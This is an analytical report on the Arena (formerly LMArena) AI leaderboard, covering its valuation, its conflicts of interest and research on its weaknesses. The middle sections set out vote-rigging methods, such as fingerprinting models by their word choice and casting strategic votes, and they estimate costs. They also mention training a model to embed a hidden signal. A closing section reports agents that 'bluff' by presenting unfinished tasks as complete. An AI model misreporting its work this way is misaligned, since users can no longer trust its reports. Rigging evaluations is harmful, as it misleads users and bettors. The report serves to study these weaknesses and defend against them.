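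### Mercor and Scale AI

Two larger companies sell human judgments of AI models' work to many of the same kinds of customers. Mercor finds doctors, lawyers and other experts to grade models' answers, and Scale AI pays workers for each labeling task. Sacra's estimates allow a comparison of their prices with LMArena's:

| Company | Date of valuation | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
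| Scale AI | June 2025 | $29 billion | $1.5 billion | 19 |
| Mercor | October 2025 | $10 billion | About $500 million | 20 |
| LMArena | January 2026 | $1.7 billion | $30 million | 57 |

At Mercor's multiple, LMArena would have been worth $600 million in January, the same as its reported valuation in May, when it had no revenue. It would have needed a run rate of $85 million to justify $1.7 billion at that multiple.

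But the companies may keep different shares of their revenue. Mercor charges laboratories $60 to $200 an hour for an expert's time, and much of that has to go to the expert. If a company like Mercor passed on 70 cents of every dollar, a price of 20 times revenue would be 67 times what it kept, a higher multiple than LMArena's. LMArena doesn't pay its voters, but it does pay for the models' answers. Those answers would cost about a quarter of its $30 million run rate at one cent per conversation, and more than twice its revenue at ten cents. Without LMArena's accounts, outsiders can't tell whether its revenue was more profitable than Mercor's or much less.

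The comparison also depends on growth, since a company that has been selling for less than four months can multiply its revenue more easily than one that already takes in $1.5 billion a year. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue reached $2 billion by June 2026, which would lower its October valuation from 20 times revenue to five. Scale's multiple is the weaker comparison because its valuation comes from an investment by Meta, an AI developer with its own use for training data.

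An investor in the round who wants a 20% annual return for five years needs LMArena to be worth $4.2 billion in January 2031, assuming it issues no more shares. If buyers then paid ten times annual revenue, LMArena would need about $420 million in revenue a year, or 14 times its December run rate.

### Why investors paid it, and who objected

LMArena gives users free access to models in exchange for their questions and votes, and Felicis based its case on this exchange. Senkut and colleagues called the free site "foundational to the business" for this reason. They thought votes from people with real questions were better than conventional data labeling, and that laboratories had come to depend on those votes.

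The laboratories' behavior supports much of this. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on the site under the code name "summit" before releasing it, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026), and the December run rate shows that customers would pay for such tests. Deng went further in the press release, calling LMArena "essential infrastructure for every lab and enterprise". The evidence that it was essential for enterprises was thin, because the customers LMArena named in the announcement were OpenAI, Google and xAI, all of which develop their own models.

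LMArena's market would be much larger if ordinary businesses also paid. The Next Web's *Who decides the best AI?* (2026) argued that they had good reason to, because suppliers' claims and standard benchmarks often fail to predict how reliable a model will be in use, and testing models internally is slow and expensive. Angelopoulos described possible products in a January interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026). LMArena could analyze how a client's staff used AI, and might eventually match each person or organization with the most suitable model. It also planned to show speed and cost alongside the scores. These were still plans, and a business that only wanted to know which models ranked highest could already check the free leaderboard.

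Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had described a similar ambition at the seed round, comparing LMArena to continuous integration, the automatic testing that programmers run whenever they change their code. Customers who used LMArena that often would provide steady income. In January, though, the company was still selling evaluations that depended on human votes.

Some of the price probably also reflected the market. Kalita, who covered the round for Reuters, described it as part of a continuing rush of money into AI startups. TBPN Digest noted that finance commentators on Twitter were skeptical of the valuation. The Next Web supported the investors' reasoning but pointed to competition from Scale's SEAL Showdown and warned that the preferences of LMArena's active users might not match a particular profession's needs.

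The harshest criticism was of the votes themselves. In an essay, Surge AI, which sells human-made training data and so competes for the same budgets, compared LMArena to a medical system that ranked doctors by popular vote after two seconds of listening. Surge AI must have written the essay before the Series A became public, because it gives the valuation as $600 million. But a user named jumploops posted it on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, around the time of the announcement, under the title *LMArena is a cancer on AI*.

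In the discussion that followed, one commenter argued that unpaid people don't read closely enough to give a useful verdict. Another replied that paid people would aim for the largest payout. Their disagreement matters for the valuation because free votes are LMArena's main cost advantage over Mercor and Scale. If laboratories decided that the votes were careless, they could spend the same money on experts instead.

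## What the votes measure and how they can be manipulated

### Surge AI's check of 500 votes

Surge AI based its charge of careless voting on its own review of 500 votes from the leaderboard, in which it disagreed with 52% of them. In one battle, the user preferred an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has almost twice the area (117 square inches, compared with about 64). In another, the winning answer put one of Dorothy's lines in *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene, while the losing answer got it right.

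In the body of its essay, Surge AI did not explain how it chose the 500 votes or whether its reviewers already knew which answer had won. It also gave no measurement to support its claim that voters skim for two seconds.

The 52% disagreement rate is surprisingly high, because reviewers choosing between the same two answers would have disagreed with about half of the votes if users had tossed a coin. Taken at face value, it means that votes don't indicate which answer is better. The graduate students who checked votes for the 2024 paper disagreed with users in only 17% to 27% of battles. But one model in each of those battles was clearly stronger, and disagreement should be more common when both models are good.

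Chen and colleagues looked at 646,299 decided votes on pairs of models rated at least 20 points apart, and the higher-rated model won 66.7% of them. The votes therefore can't all be random, because every model would then win about half of its battles.

But consistent votes can still be wrong. If most users like a confident answer and few check it, a model that confidently makes false statements will gain points, and more votes will only narrow the margin of error around a misleading score. Style control doesn't correct for false statements. LMArena filters out people whose voting looks abnormal, so Surge AI exaggerated when it wrote that LMArena had no quality control. Surge AI's narrower complaint, that users who repeatedly miss false statements can keep voting, is harder to address because most prompts come without a correct answer to check against.

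A commenter on jumploops's Hacker News post thought the essay's premise was that the average person is no longer smart enough to help improve AI models. The cake pan is a poor example of that, because anyone could have caught the error with a ruler.

### How two votes can change the leader

Some of the leaderboard's fragility has little to do with the voters. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they would have to remove to change which model ranked first. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores to confirm the result.

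Removing two votes from a sample of 57,477 in Chatbot Arena changed which model ranked first. The two votes had favored models ranked 43rd and 45th over GPT-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. Without them, GPT-4-1106-preview moved from second place to first, ahead of a newer version of GPT-4. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

This was possible because the top two models were almost level. Suppose the runner-up has won 70% of its 4,000 battles and trails by a third of a point. Its score has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the gap is too small to show which model is better. Removing one defeat by an opponent it should beat 85% of the time raises its score by about 0.18 points. Removing two raises it by about 0.35, enough to take the lead. A defeat by a weak opponent affects the score more than a defeat by a strong one, because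 it is less likely under the Bradley–Terry model.

Huang and colleagues ran the same test on other leaderboards and on two sports:

| Data | Results removed to change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
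| ATP tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues thought that MT-bench, a test with 80 fixed questions, was probably stable because of its expert judges and carefully written questions. But MT-bench ranked only six models, which makes a near-tie at the top less likely. The basketball result also suggests that rankings can be this fragile without careless voting. Basketball results don't depend on votes, but removing 17 of almost 110,000 results still changed the leading team.

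The test was a worst case, because Huang and colleagues searched for the votes that mattered most. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Huang and colleagues also cited an experiment closer to Surge AI's complaint, in which Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes with random choices and two models moved by up to five places.

Readers can reduce the near-tie problem by treating models with overlapping margins of error as equal, but this doesn't remove it, because there is still a cutoff at which two margins stop overlapping. Huang and colleagues found leaderboards on which one model was the only leader even by this stricter method, but lost that position when the researchers removed a small share of the votes.

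### What it takes to rig the votes

A dishonest user can add votes but can't delete other people's. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated how many added votes it would take to manipulate the leaderboard. The research team, from Google, Berkeley and three other universities, included all three of LMArena's founders.

Someone rigging the votes first has to recognize the model they want to promote, even though the site hides the models' names. Asking "Who are you?" revealed the model's family more than 90% of the time, but the site already discarded votes from such conversations. The team instead collected 50 answers to the same prompt from each of 22 models and trained a simple program to recognize the target model by its choice of words. With the best prompts, the program was right more than 95% of the time.

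The team then simulated a vote rigger on a copy of the leaderboard with about 1.7 million real votes. The rigger started battles, voted for the target model whenever the program recognized it, and otherwise didn't vote.

| Target model | Change in rank | Rigged votes | Conversations started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
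| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The rigger had to start so many conversations because the target appeared in only about one battle out of 65. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to avoid this waste by voting in every battle. The Bradley–Terry model calculates all the scores together, so a vote on two other models can still help the target. If the target is just behind model B, a vote for model C over B lowers B's score and may let the target pass B.

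This method requires the rigger to recognize every model, but it needs only hundreds of rigged votes to improve a model's rank. In one simulation, about 27,000 ordinary votes moved Phi-3-small, a Microsoft model, up one place, while rigging moved it up 15.

### The defenses and what they cost a rigger

Both teams warned Chatbot Arena in the late summer of 2024, months before they published. The site already had bot protection, limits on how often a user could act, and a system for detecting malicious users. By January 2025 it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test to tell people from bots. Chatbot Arena said at the time that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

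Without any such defenses, rigging is very cheap. The Google and Berkeley team estimated that the main expense would be $440 to train the program that recognizes the target. If riggers had to use a new prompt each time, they would need to retrain the program for each one, at about $2.20 a prompt, and moving Gemini from second place to first would cost about $99,000. LMArena later adopted a milder form of this defense by limiting votes from repeated prompts.

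A bill of $99,000 would discourage a prankster, but a large AI laboratory could easily afford it. A laboratory could also recognize its own model more easily, either by recording everything the model writes and comparing the answers or by training the model to include a hidden signal.

Another proposed defense is to look for people whose votes differ from everyone else's. But a rigger can avoid suspicion by voting in line with the published ranking in battles that don't involve the target model. The team therefore suggested publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copied them would stand out. This would catch more riggers but also give honest readers a less accurate ranking. The team conceded that almost nothing could stop a well-funded rigger who hired many real people to vote.

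Logins make it harder to create many accounts, but in late 2025 many people still used the site without logging in, so the protection was incomplete.

### Honest votes on well-chosen questions

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, November 2026) showed that people can manipulate the ranking without casting any false votes, by choosing which questions to ask. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, for example, its supporters can raise its rank by writing to the site in Hungarian and voting honestly, because their votes give Hungarian more weight in the ranking.

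Using a public sample of about 100,000 votes, Fleisig and colleagues raised a model built by the startup Reka from 33rd place to 18th by adding Hungarian prompts. They raised a small Llama model from 38th to 23rd by adding Croatian ones. Ranks began to change after they added as few as 500 prompts.

These gains are probably overestimated. Fleisig and colleagues created the extra votes by copying battles already in the sample, and they included any language with at least 20 battles. A model that had won a few Croatian battles by chance would therefore also win thousands of copies of them. But the method does not depend on rare languages, because models still rose by up to 14 places when the team instead sorted prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematics.

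Providers can also raise a model's rank by submitting more models. Suppose model C usually loses to A but beats A's rival, B. Adding copies of C gives A more wins and B more losses. One model rose from 19th place to 4th after the addition of ten copies of the model that helped it most, though most gains were between one and seven places. Combining this method with chosen prompts raised one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten.

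Fleisig and colleagues traced these weaknesses to a similarity between the Bradley–Terry model and the Borda count, an election method that gives candidates more points the higher each voter ranks them. Kiribati uses the Borda count in some elections, and political scientists have documented insincere voting and the nomination of extra candidates there. Nauru uses a version in which points drop steeply after first place, and those tactics seem to work much less well there. When Fleisig and colleagues applied similar weights to the AI ranking, the largest gain from added copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

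The researchers did not test vote manipulation on the live site, where the main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes. In their sample, fewer than 2,000 false votes raised a model two or three places. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard, so the same rise would take about 100,000 false votes on the text leaderboard. The code and search leaderboards are closer in size to the sample and easier to manipulate.

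The leaderboard's large vote total offers less protection against manipulation of a new model's score, which depends on far fewer votes. Suppose a new model has 5,000 votes against opponents of about its own strength and is 3 points behind the leader. Each extra win raises its score by about 0.07 points, so 43 wins would close the gap. If the site chose among 300 models with equal probability, someone rigging the votes would need to start about 6,500 conversations to get 43 battles that include the new model. Limits on each person's activity are therefore a better defense than a large vote total.

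### Bets on first place

People with no connection to an AI laboratory can also profit from a change at the top of the leaderboard. Kalshi and Polymarket, two exchanges where customers bet on future events, use it to decide which bets pay out. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, the terms for one of these bets, specifies that the Chatbot Arena leaderboard determines the outcome.

Both exchanges have bets that settle on 31 December 2026. According to DeFi Rate, a website that follows prediction markets, Kalshi will check the text leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern time and Polymarket will check it at noon. Both use the ranking without style control, so the length and formatting of a model's answers can affect which bets win.

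The exchanges also have to name a winner when the gap between the leaders is within Arena's margins of error. Kalshi breaks a tie in rank with the Arena score, and Polymarket also uses decimals that Arena doesn't display, so a fraction of a point can decide a bet without showing which model is better. If two companies are still tied, Polymarket uses alphabetical order. Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026* gives the example of Google finishing ahead of xAI.

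A bettor who rigged the ranking would need the lead only at a time the exchange has announced in advance, while a laboratory would want it to last. Under Kalshi's terms, corrections made after the contract expires don't count, so the bettor could keep the winnings even if Arena later found and removed the false votes.

The sums bet are large enough to matter. Struct's *will meta have a 1 ai model this year* listed $1.81 million in trading on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026. Some of that was probably the same money changing hands several times, and a rigger can win only what other people are willing to bet. There is no sign so far that a bettor has tried to rig the votes.

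### Voters became harder to please

Chen and colleagues could attribute the growing share of "both are bad" votes to rising standards only if the models themselves had not changed, so they used only open models with fixed weights and dated versions that developers had promised not to alter, such as the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They left out 23 models whose names could refer to different versions at different times. They then followed 2,231 pairs of the remaining models, comparing each pair only with itself over time.

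Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

A change in who was voting can't fully explain this. Among voters whom Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month, the rise was 1.90 points a month. They identified voters by internet address, which several people may share. Newcomers were also stricter from their first vote, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived, perhaps because they had become used to better AI elsewhere.

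Harder questions could also have explained the rise. After Chen and colleagues accounted for the language, difficulty and length of the prompts, the rise was still 1.57 points per month. But the data did not include the prompts, so the researchers couldn't check whether people judged the same question more harshly later.

The models on the site improved greatly between May 2023 and August 2024. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet the share of all battles in which voters rejected both answers rose slightly, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, so that share alone does not show whether models have improved.

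Arena scores are less exposed to this problem because they rely mainly on comparisons. The stronger model's share of decided votes fell during 2023 and was flat in 2024. From December 2023, it stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below its May 2023 level. Few people were voting in the early months, so the fall may not mean much. If it was real, the same two models would appear closer together in 2024 than in 2023. For example, a drop from 71.5% to 66.5% reduces the gap between their Arena scores from 160 points to about 120.

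How "both are bad" votes are counted can also narrow the gaps between models' scores. In their own ratings, Chen and colleagues counted each such vote as half a win for each model. If 64% of all votes pick a winner and the stronger model gets two-thirds of those, it leads by about 75 points. Suppose "both are bad" votes then rise by 14 percentage points, roughly the increase over the first eight months of 2024, and decided votes fall by the same amount. The lead shrinks to 58 points, even though the stronger model still wins two-thirds of the decided votes.

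Comparing a score from 2023 with one from 2026 therefore shows which model is stronger more reliably than how much stronger it is, and it can't show that users in 2026 were more satisfied. Chen and colleagues suggested keeping some unchanged models on a site as a reference. When they used other models' battles to correct for rising standards, the average increase in "both are bad" votes on a model's own pairs fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Arena retires older models, which makes such a correction harder over long periods.

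### The case for the votes

The best defense of the votes is that many of their errors cancel out. If half of all voters choose at random, a model that careful voters would prefer 64% of the time will win 57% of its battles. Its lead will appear to be 49 points instead of 100, but it will still rank first. The site needs about four times as many votes to establish a lead of half the size, but it has more than 5 million, so it can tolerate many careless ones.

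Users' new questions also cover needs that nobody thought to put in a test. Even Singh and colleagues, who had accused the site of favoring large laboratories, wrote on a conference slide that large-scale evaluation by users can provide a valuable signal if "done right".

Separate rankings for fields such as law and medicine partly address Surge AI's objection, because people who work in a field should notice more errors. But these rankings are only as good as LMArena's method of identifying those people. If LMArena sorted votes by the topic of the question, the legal ranking would include votes from tenants asking about a broken boiler as well as from lawyers.

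Evidence that the leaderboard agrees with other measures is weaker. The 2024 expert check covered only two pairs of models. The leaderboard correlates closely with ArenaHard, but ArenaHard's questions came from Chatbot Arena's own users, so the correlation is not independent evidence.

In April 2026, Anthropic was the clear favorite in the bets on the leaderboard, according to DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April*, and it also led the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Bettors favored a version of Claude Opus 4.6, but the top model on the index was Claude Opus 4.7, which had come out only that month and may not yet have had enough votes. Anthropic's lead in both rankings could easily be a coincidence, because only a few companies compete for first place.

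## Whether a company paid by AI labs can rank them neutrally

Outsiders who want to rig the leaderboard have to get past Arena's defenses, but its staff decide which models to show, which votes to discard and how to turn the rest into scores. The company gets most of its money from the laboratories it ranks. Angelopoulos reported in *$100M in eight months* that Arena's sales had reached an annualized run rate of $100 million by June 2026.

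### Customers, suppliers and shareholders

Laboratories buy evaluations mainly to find out where their models fail, especially on requests that their competitors' models handle well. In Frontier Systems' 2026 interview *Anastasios Angelopoulos of Arena*, Angelopoulos said that a famous company's model sometimes returned an empty file when asked to build a website. The interview was friendly, since one of the hosts, Midha, was LMArena's founding chief executive.

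The labs that pay Arena also supply the models it ranks. Endeavor's *Arena AI* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek as companies that submit models both before and after release. Arena can buy access to a released model, but it can test an unreleased one only if the developer agrees. Unreleased models attract many users, as Google's Nano Banana did. A lab could therefore hurt Arena by taking its next code-named model elsewhere, even if it kept its contract. No lab is publicly known to have threatened this.

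Some of Arena's investors have also backed labs on its leaderboard. Lightspeed and Andreessen Horowitz took part in both of Arena's 2026 rounds. Lightspeed led Anthropic's $3.5 billion round in March 2025, and Andreessen Horowitz invested in xAI in 2024. Preqin's *Arena* lists Khosla Ventures and Lightspeed as leaders of the October 2026 round. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI. Felicis's known link is through Peter Deng, the observer on Arena's board, who was a vice president at OpenAI before he joined Felicis in 2025.

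Equity's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* (2026), which summarizes the TechCrunch podcast's March interview with the founders, counts OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google among LMArena's investors. This is probably a mistake, because no AI lab appears in LMArena's January list of investors or Preqin's October list. LMArena's list for the seed round ends with "and others", so it doesn't rule out a small early stake.

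An investor with shares in both Arena and an AI lab could gain from a biased ranking even if it ruined Arena. Suppose a firm owns 10% of Arena, worth $170 million at the January valuation, and 1% of a lab worth $500 billion. If the lab's value rose by 3.4%, the firm's gain would cover the loss of its whole Arena stake. But Arena's investors have backed rival labs, so they would not agree on which one to favor, and they don't calculate the scores. Nothing suggests that any of them has tried to influence the ranking.

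### The founders' defense

Angelopoulos and Chiang repeated to Equity that no company can pay for a place on the public leaderboard or to have a bad score removed. Providers don't have to pay for a listing, and in *AI Evaluations*, the launch post for its paid service, LMArena promised to treat all released models equally.

One of Arena's rules makes this promise somewhat more credible. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not pause or stop the test, and it publishes the score at the end. A paying laboratory can't keep a public model's disappointing score from being published, though it can still withdraw a private variant.

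Arena also counts only anonymous votes, which keeps voters from favoring a brand, but its own staff know which model is which.

On Frontier Systems, Angelopoulos compared Arena to a referee. He argued that players don't judge their own games and that customers can't rely on laboratories to report their own results correctly, which is a good reason to want an outside evaluator. Sports leagues pay their referees too, but unlike Arena, referees don't usually sell competitors private advice on how to improve.

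His main argument is that Arena's business would have no value if the company were not neutral, because "nobody will believe us". TBPN Digest reports that he gave a similar answer in January, saying that even a nine-figure payment for first place would not be worth taking.

### Large bribes and small favors

The argument is convincing for a bribe of that size. If LMArena had taken $100 million for first place in January, it would have put a $1.7 billion company at risk. Even ignoring ethics, the deal would have made sense financially only if the chance of exposure was below about 6%. The real chance would have been much higher, because thousands of people would have tried the supposed winner and rival labs would have tested it closely.

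A small favor is less risky. Suppose a customer worth $6 million a year wants its private variant tested before a competitor's. If the favor has a 1% chance of becoming public, and the scandal would cost the company a tenth of its $1.7 billion value, the expected loss is only $1.7 million. Apart from the valuation, these figures are invented, but the reasoning holds for any favor that is hard to detect and easy to explain away. A manager could also grant such a favor without considering it corrupt, since most companies look after their best customers.

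Arena has some protection against bias because its customers compete with each other. A favor for OpenAI would harm Google, which has the staff to notice and a reason to complain. The most likely bias is therefore one that favors all the paying labs over universities and small developers, since it would not upset any major customer.

Angelopoulos agreed on Frontier Systems that Arena is better off with many independent developers, because its business would lose value without them. He is probably right in the long run, since a ranking of only two companies would be of little use. In any given quarter, though, Arena earns more from a large laboratory than from a university group that may never buy anything.

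### Could money change a score?

No one has produced evidence that LMArena changed a score for a customer, and there is a little evidence against it. According to Equity, Anthropic's Claude led the ranking for expert fields such as law and medicine in March 2026, and Anthropic was not among the customers LMArena had named in January. Anthropic may have been an unnamed customer, though. A proper test would compare what each laboratory pays with how its models rank, but LMArena has not published those payments.

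Anyone who wanted to change a model's score would probably change which votes are counted, not the published formula. If a model had won half of its 5,000 battles, discarding 70 of its defeats, or 1.4% of its votes, would raise its score by about 5 points. Arena already discards far more than that for legitimate reasons, such as limiting repeated prompts. The founders told Equity that staff also look at voting patterns, mouse clicks and users' reputations to find bots and biased voters. The site needs these checks, but outsiders can't see the votes they remove.

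Arena writes in its policy that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data", but it releases only a fraction of its data, which limits what an audit could find. An auditor with 1,000 published battles between two models would probably notice a false gain of 50 points but would miss one of 5 points. Arena also chooses which votes to publish, so the auditor has to trust that they are representative.

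In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) proposed releasing all of Arena's data, arguing that this would make the leaderboard fairer. His main concern was that some providers had collected much more of the data than others. Full release would also help with auditing, but it would expose users' conversations and give away data that Arena sells. Arena says it withholds complete conversation logs partly for privacy.

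A more limited release would avoid most of these problems. To recalculate the scores, an auditor needs to know which models competed in each battle, which one won, how much the battle counted, and how the answers differed in length and formatting. Arena could publish this data without any prompts or answers. It would be of little use to a rival training a model. If it included the discarded votes, outsiders could also check the filters.

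### Could money buy better access?

The evidence of unequal treatment is strong, but it does not show that payment caused the inequality. Singh and colleagues found that the largest laboratories received far more private tests and user data than others. Their records end in April 2025, five months before LMArena launched its paid service. The big laboratories already had this advantage because they built more models and knew they could test them privately.

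It is unclear whether payment has since widened the gap. Arena promises a free public leaderboard but doesn't state in its policy whether providers have to pay for private tests. Providers can test several variants "subject to our system's constraints", while buyers of AI Evaluations get a contract with delivery dates. To meet those dates, Arena has to give a paying customer's model enough battles in time, and other providers would have to wait if there weren't enough for everyone.

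LMArena probably collects enough votes to test unreleased models from small laboratories as well as large ones. Felicis reported about 4 million votes a month around the time of the Series A, and up to four battles in five can include an unreleased model. At 3,000 votes per variant, that is enough for more than 1,000 variants a month, though fewer in specialized categories. LMArena reported a little over 400 evaluations in the seven months before January 2026. The price is therefore more likely to deter a small laboratory than a wait for votes.

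LMArena's older policy allowed providers to receive samples of up to 20% of the votes from a test of an unreleased model. The company now says it shares conversation data with providers, but doesn't give a limit. Outsiders can't tell how much each provider receives, or whether paying customers receive more.

An outsider could repeat part of the Cohere researchers' study by starting thousands of battles and counting the code names. This would show roughly which companies test most, but not what they pay or learn. Arena's obligations to its customers make that harder to find out. When Angelopoulos discussed Meta's tests on Latent Space, he said that LMArena could not disclose all the details. Customers expect such confidentiality, but the public needs a neutral evaluator to disclose those details. In June 2026, Angelopoulos wrote that Arena works with laboratories to evaluate their models "transparently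 and openly". That describes the public leaderboard fairly well, but the results of private tests go only to the provider.

### Could money influence what Arena measures?

Arena could help its customers without changing any votes, by choosing what to rank and how. One such choice is how to treat refusals. Angelopoulos acknowledged on Frontier Systems that people dislike it when a model refuses a request, and that this affects the rankings. Arena filters out the most harmful material, such as images of child sexual abuse, but otherwise a cautious model tends to lose votes to a more permissive one, even though a school or a bank might prefer the cautious model.

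Angelopoulos said the company had considered ratings like those for films, with a separate ranking for models at each level. It had not introduced them because, he said, the right level of safety is a value judgment for users to make. That is reasonable, but by publishing a single ranking the company makes part of that judgment for them.

Arena also decides which models can appear. Its April 2026 policy allowed models that were generally available to the public. By October it had limited the leaderboard to "first-party foundation models" and required any API or service offering them to be open to the public worldwide. This seems to exclude a startup that adapts another company's model, or a service open to only one country. Arena may have wanted to keep out near-copies and products that pass questions on to other companies' models, but the rule also narrows the field toward the large developers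 that are most likely to buy evaluations, though no evidence has emerged that a customer asked for it.

Outsiders can read about changes to Arena's ranking method in its changelog and compare the rankings with and without style control, but they can't see which rankings Arena considered and dropped, or who asked for them.

Arena's work on measuring accuracy gives some grounds for confidence in its neutrality, because a company that only wanted to please AI labs would have little reason to publish such results. Angelopoulos told Frontier Systems that reasonable people could disagree about whether Arena uses the right measure, and that the company was working on a way to grade factual accuracy. By June 2026 it was also measuring how often agents made things up.

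### Other evaluators that charge the companies they judge

Design Arena, a rival ranking, also earns most of its money from the laboratories it ranks. Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest* concludes that the business works only if its paid services stay separate from the way it distributes prompts, collects votes and calculates scores. Sacra counts paid onboarding of models among those services, whereas Arena says that nobody can pay to get onto its public leaderboard. Separating sales staff from ranking staff would make small favors harder to arrange, but Arena does not describe such a separation in its policy or its launch post for AI Evaluations.

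An evaluator can instead charge the people who choose between models. On the Latent Space podcast, Angelopoulos described Artificial Analysis as a team of consultants that reruns public benchmarks, and the host said its founders wanted to become the AI equivalent of Gartner, which advises businesses on technology. Clients choosing a supplier want accurate results, whichever lab comes first. Arena would depend less on the labs if more of its income came from such clients.

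Credit rating agencies show the limits of relying on reputation. Agencies such as Moody's originally charged investors for ratings, but in the 1970s they began charging the companies and banks whose bonds they rated. They also argued that they could not stay in business without trust, but before the 2008 financial crisis they gave their highest ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. A bank that disliked a rating could go to another agency, much as an AI lab can now take its tests to one of Arena's rivals. Arena has less discretion than the agencies did, because its scores come from votes and a published formula, while the agencies relied more on analysts' judgment.

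### The critics' own interests

The people who questioned Arena's neutrality also had something to gain. Most of the researchers who wrote the 2025 study worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. The Latent Space host remarked that those models weren't doing very well. Angelopoulos called their position respectable and thought the study came from Cohere's research side, not from the people who built its models. Surge AI, which accused voters of carelessness, sells human judgments to the same labs as Arena.

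These interests are a reason to check the criticism. The Cohere researchers worked mostly from published votes, so LMArena could challenge their figures and get some corrected, but nobody can check Surge AI's review of 500 votes in the same way.

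## Agent tests, revenue growth and a $3.1 billion valuation, February to December 2026

LMArena shortened its name to Arena on 28 January 2026, three weeks after it announced the Series A, and moved its site to arena.ai. Arena explained that a doctoral experiment comparing language models had grown into a platform for measuring how AI performs in practice. Over the following months, it kept the battles and also began measuring what AI systems do when people give them an entire task.

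### Max, a service that picks the model

On 4 February, Arena released Max, a router that reads each prompt and passes it to the model most likely to answer it well. The choice is based on more than 5 million votes, according to Arena's *Introducing Max*. The company had already entered a version in battles under the code name "theta-hat", and that version ranked first overall with a score of 1500.

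A router can outrank every model it draws on. Suppose model A scores 1500 on programming and 1400 on writing, model B has the opposite scores, and users ask about both subjects equally often. Each model scores about 1450 overall. A router that always picks the better model for the subject performs at about 1500, and one that picks the wrong model a quarter of the time performs at about 1475. If one model were best at everything, a router could at most match it.

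In May, Arena extended Max to search, images and front-end coding (building the part of a website that visitors see). According to Arena's *Multimodal Max*, Max outranked all the models it could choose from except in the two image-editing rankings, where it came second. The comparison covered only models available when Arena last trained Max, so a newer model could beat it. Arena released a version for agents on 12 October and reported that it matched the top models at 37% lower cost.

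Max is a first step toward the matching service that Angelopoulos described to TBPN in January. It also puts Arena in the odd position of judging its own product. Arena trained Max on the site's votes, and voters from the same site then judged it, an advantage that an outside company's router would not have. Such a router could not appear on the leaderboard today because Arena now admits only first-party foundation models.

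### What happens in an agent session

Arena launched Agent Mode on 4 June. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and carries out its commands.

Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler has now waited three months for a repair. She uploads forty emails and asks for a dated history of the problem and a letter requesting some of her rent back. The agent opens the files and writes a short script to sort them by date. The script fails, so the agent corrects it, runs it again and produces both documents. The tenant points out that it has confused two plumbers. The agent fixes the history, and she downloads the result.

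In a battle, she would have compared two finished letters. In Agent Mode, she sees the work of one agent, and Arena looks for signs of success or failure in the trace, the full record of what she and the agent did. Arena (2026) started with five signals:

| Signal | What Arena records | In the tenant's session |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | She approves the letter |
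| Praise vs. complaint | Whether explicit praise outnumbers explicit complaints | She writes "this is exactly what I needed" |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's fix after a correction | She accepts the new history |
| Bash recovery | How many further commands the agent needs after one of its commands fails | The second attempt works |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist | It doesn't |

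Bash is a language for typing commands to a computer. Arena counts only errors the model caused and adds a penalty if the agent gives up.

In one week around the launch, users gave the agents 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. Writing code was the largest category at 17.5%, followed by research, planning, and work with images or video at 10% to 11% each. About three-quarters of the sessions used at least one tool. The agents made 2 million tool calls and wrote 40.3 million lines of code that week, and users downloaded more than 50,000 files or folders. Almost a third of recent sessions ended with the model processing at least 128,000 tokens at once, about as much text as a long novel.

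Arena also reported that most people began by delegating a whole job, then took back some control after seeing the first response. The agents usually attempted every part of a request, but sometimes left one unfinished and presented the whole as complete, which Arena called "bluffing". It used "bluster" for agents that objected firmly to a user's instruction and then gave way under a little pressure.

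### How causal tracing assigns credit

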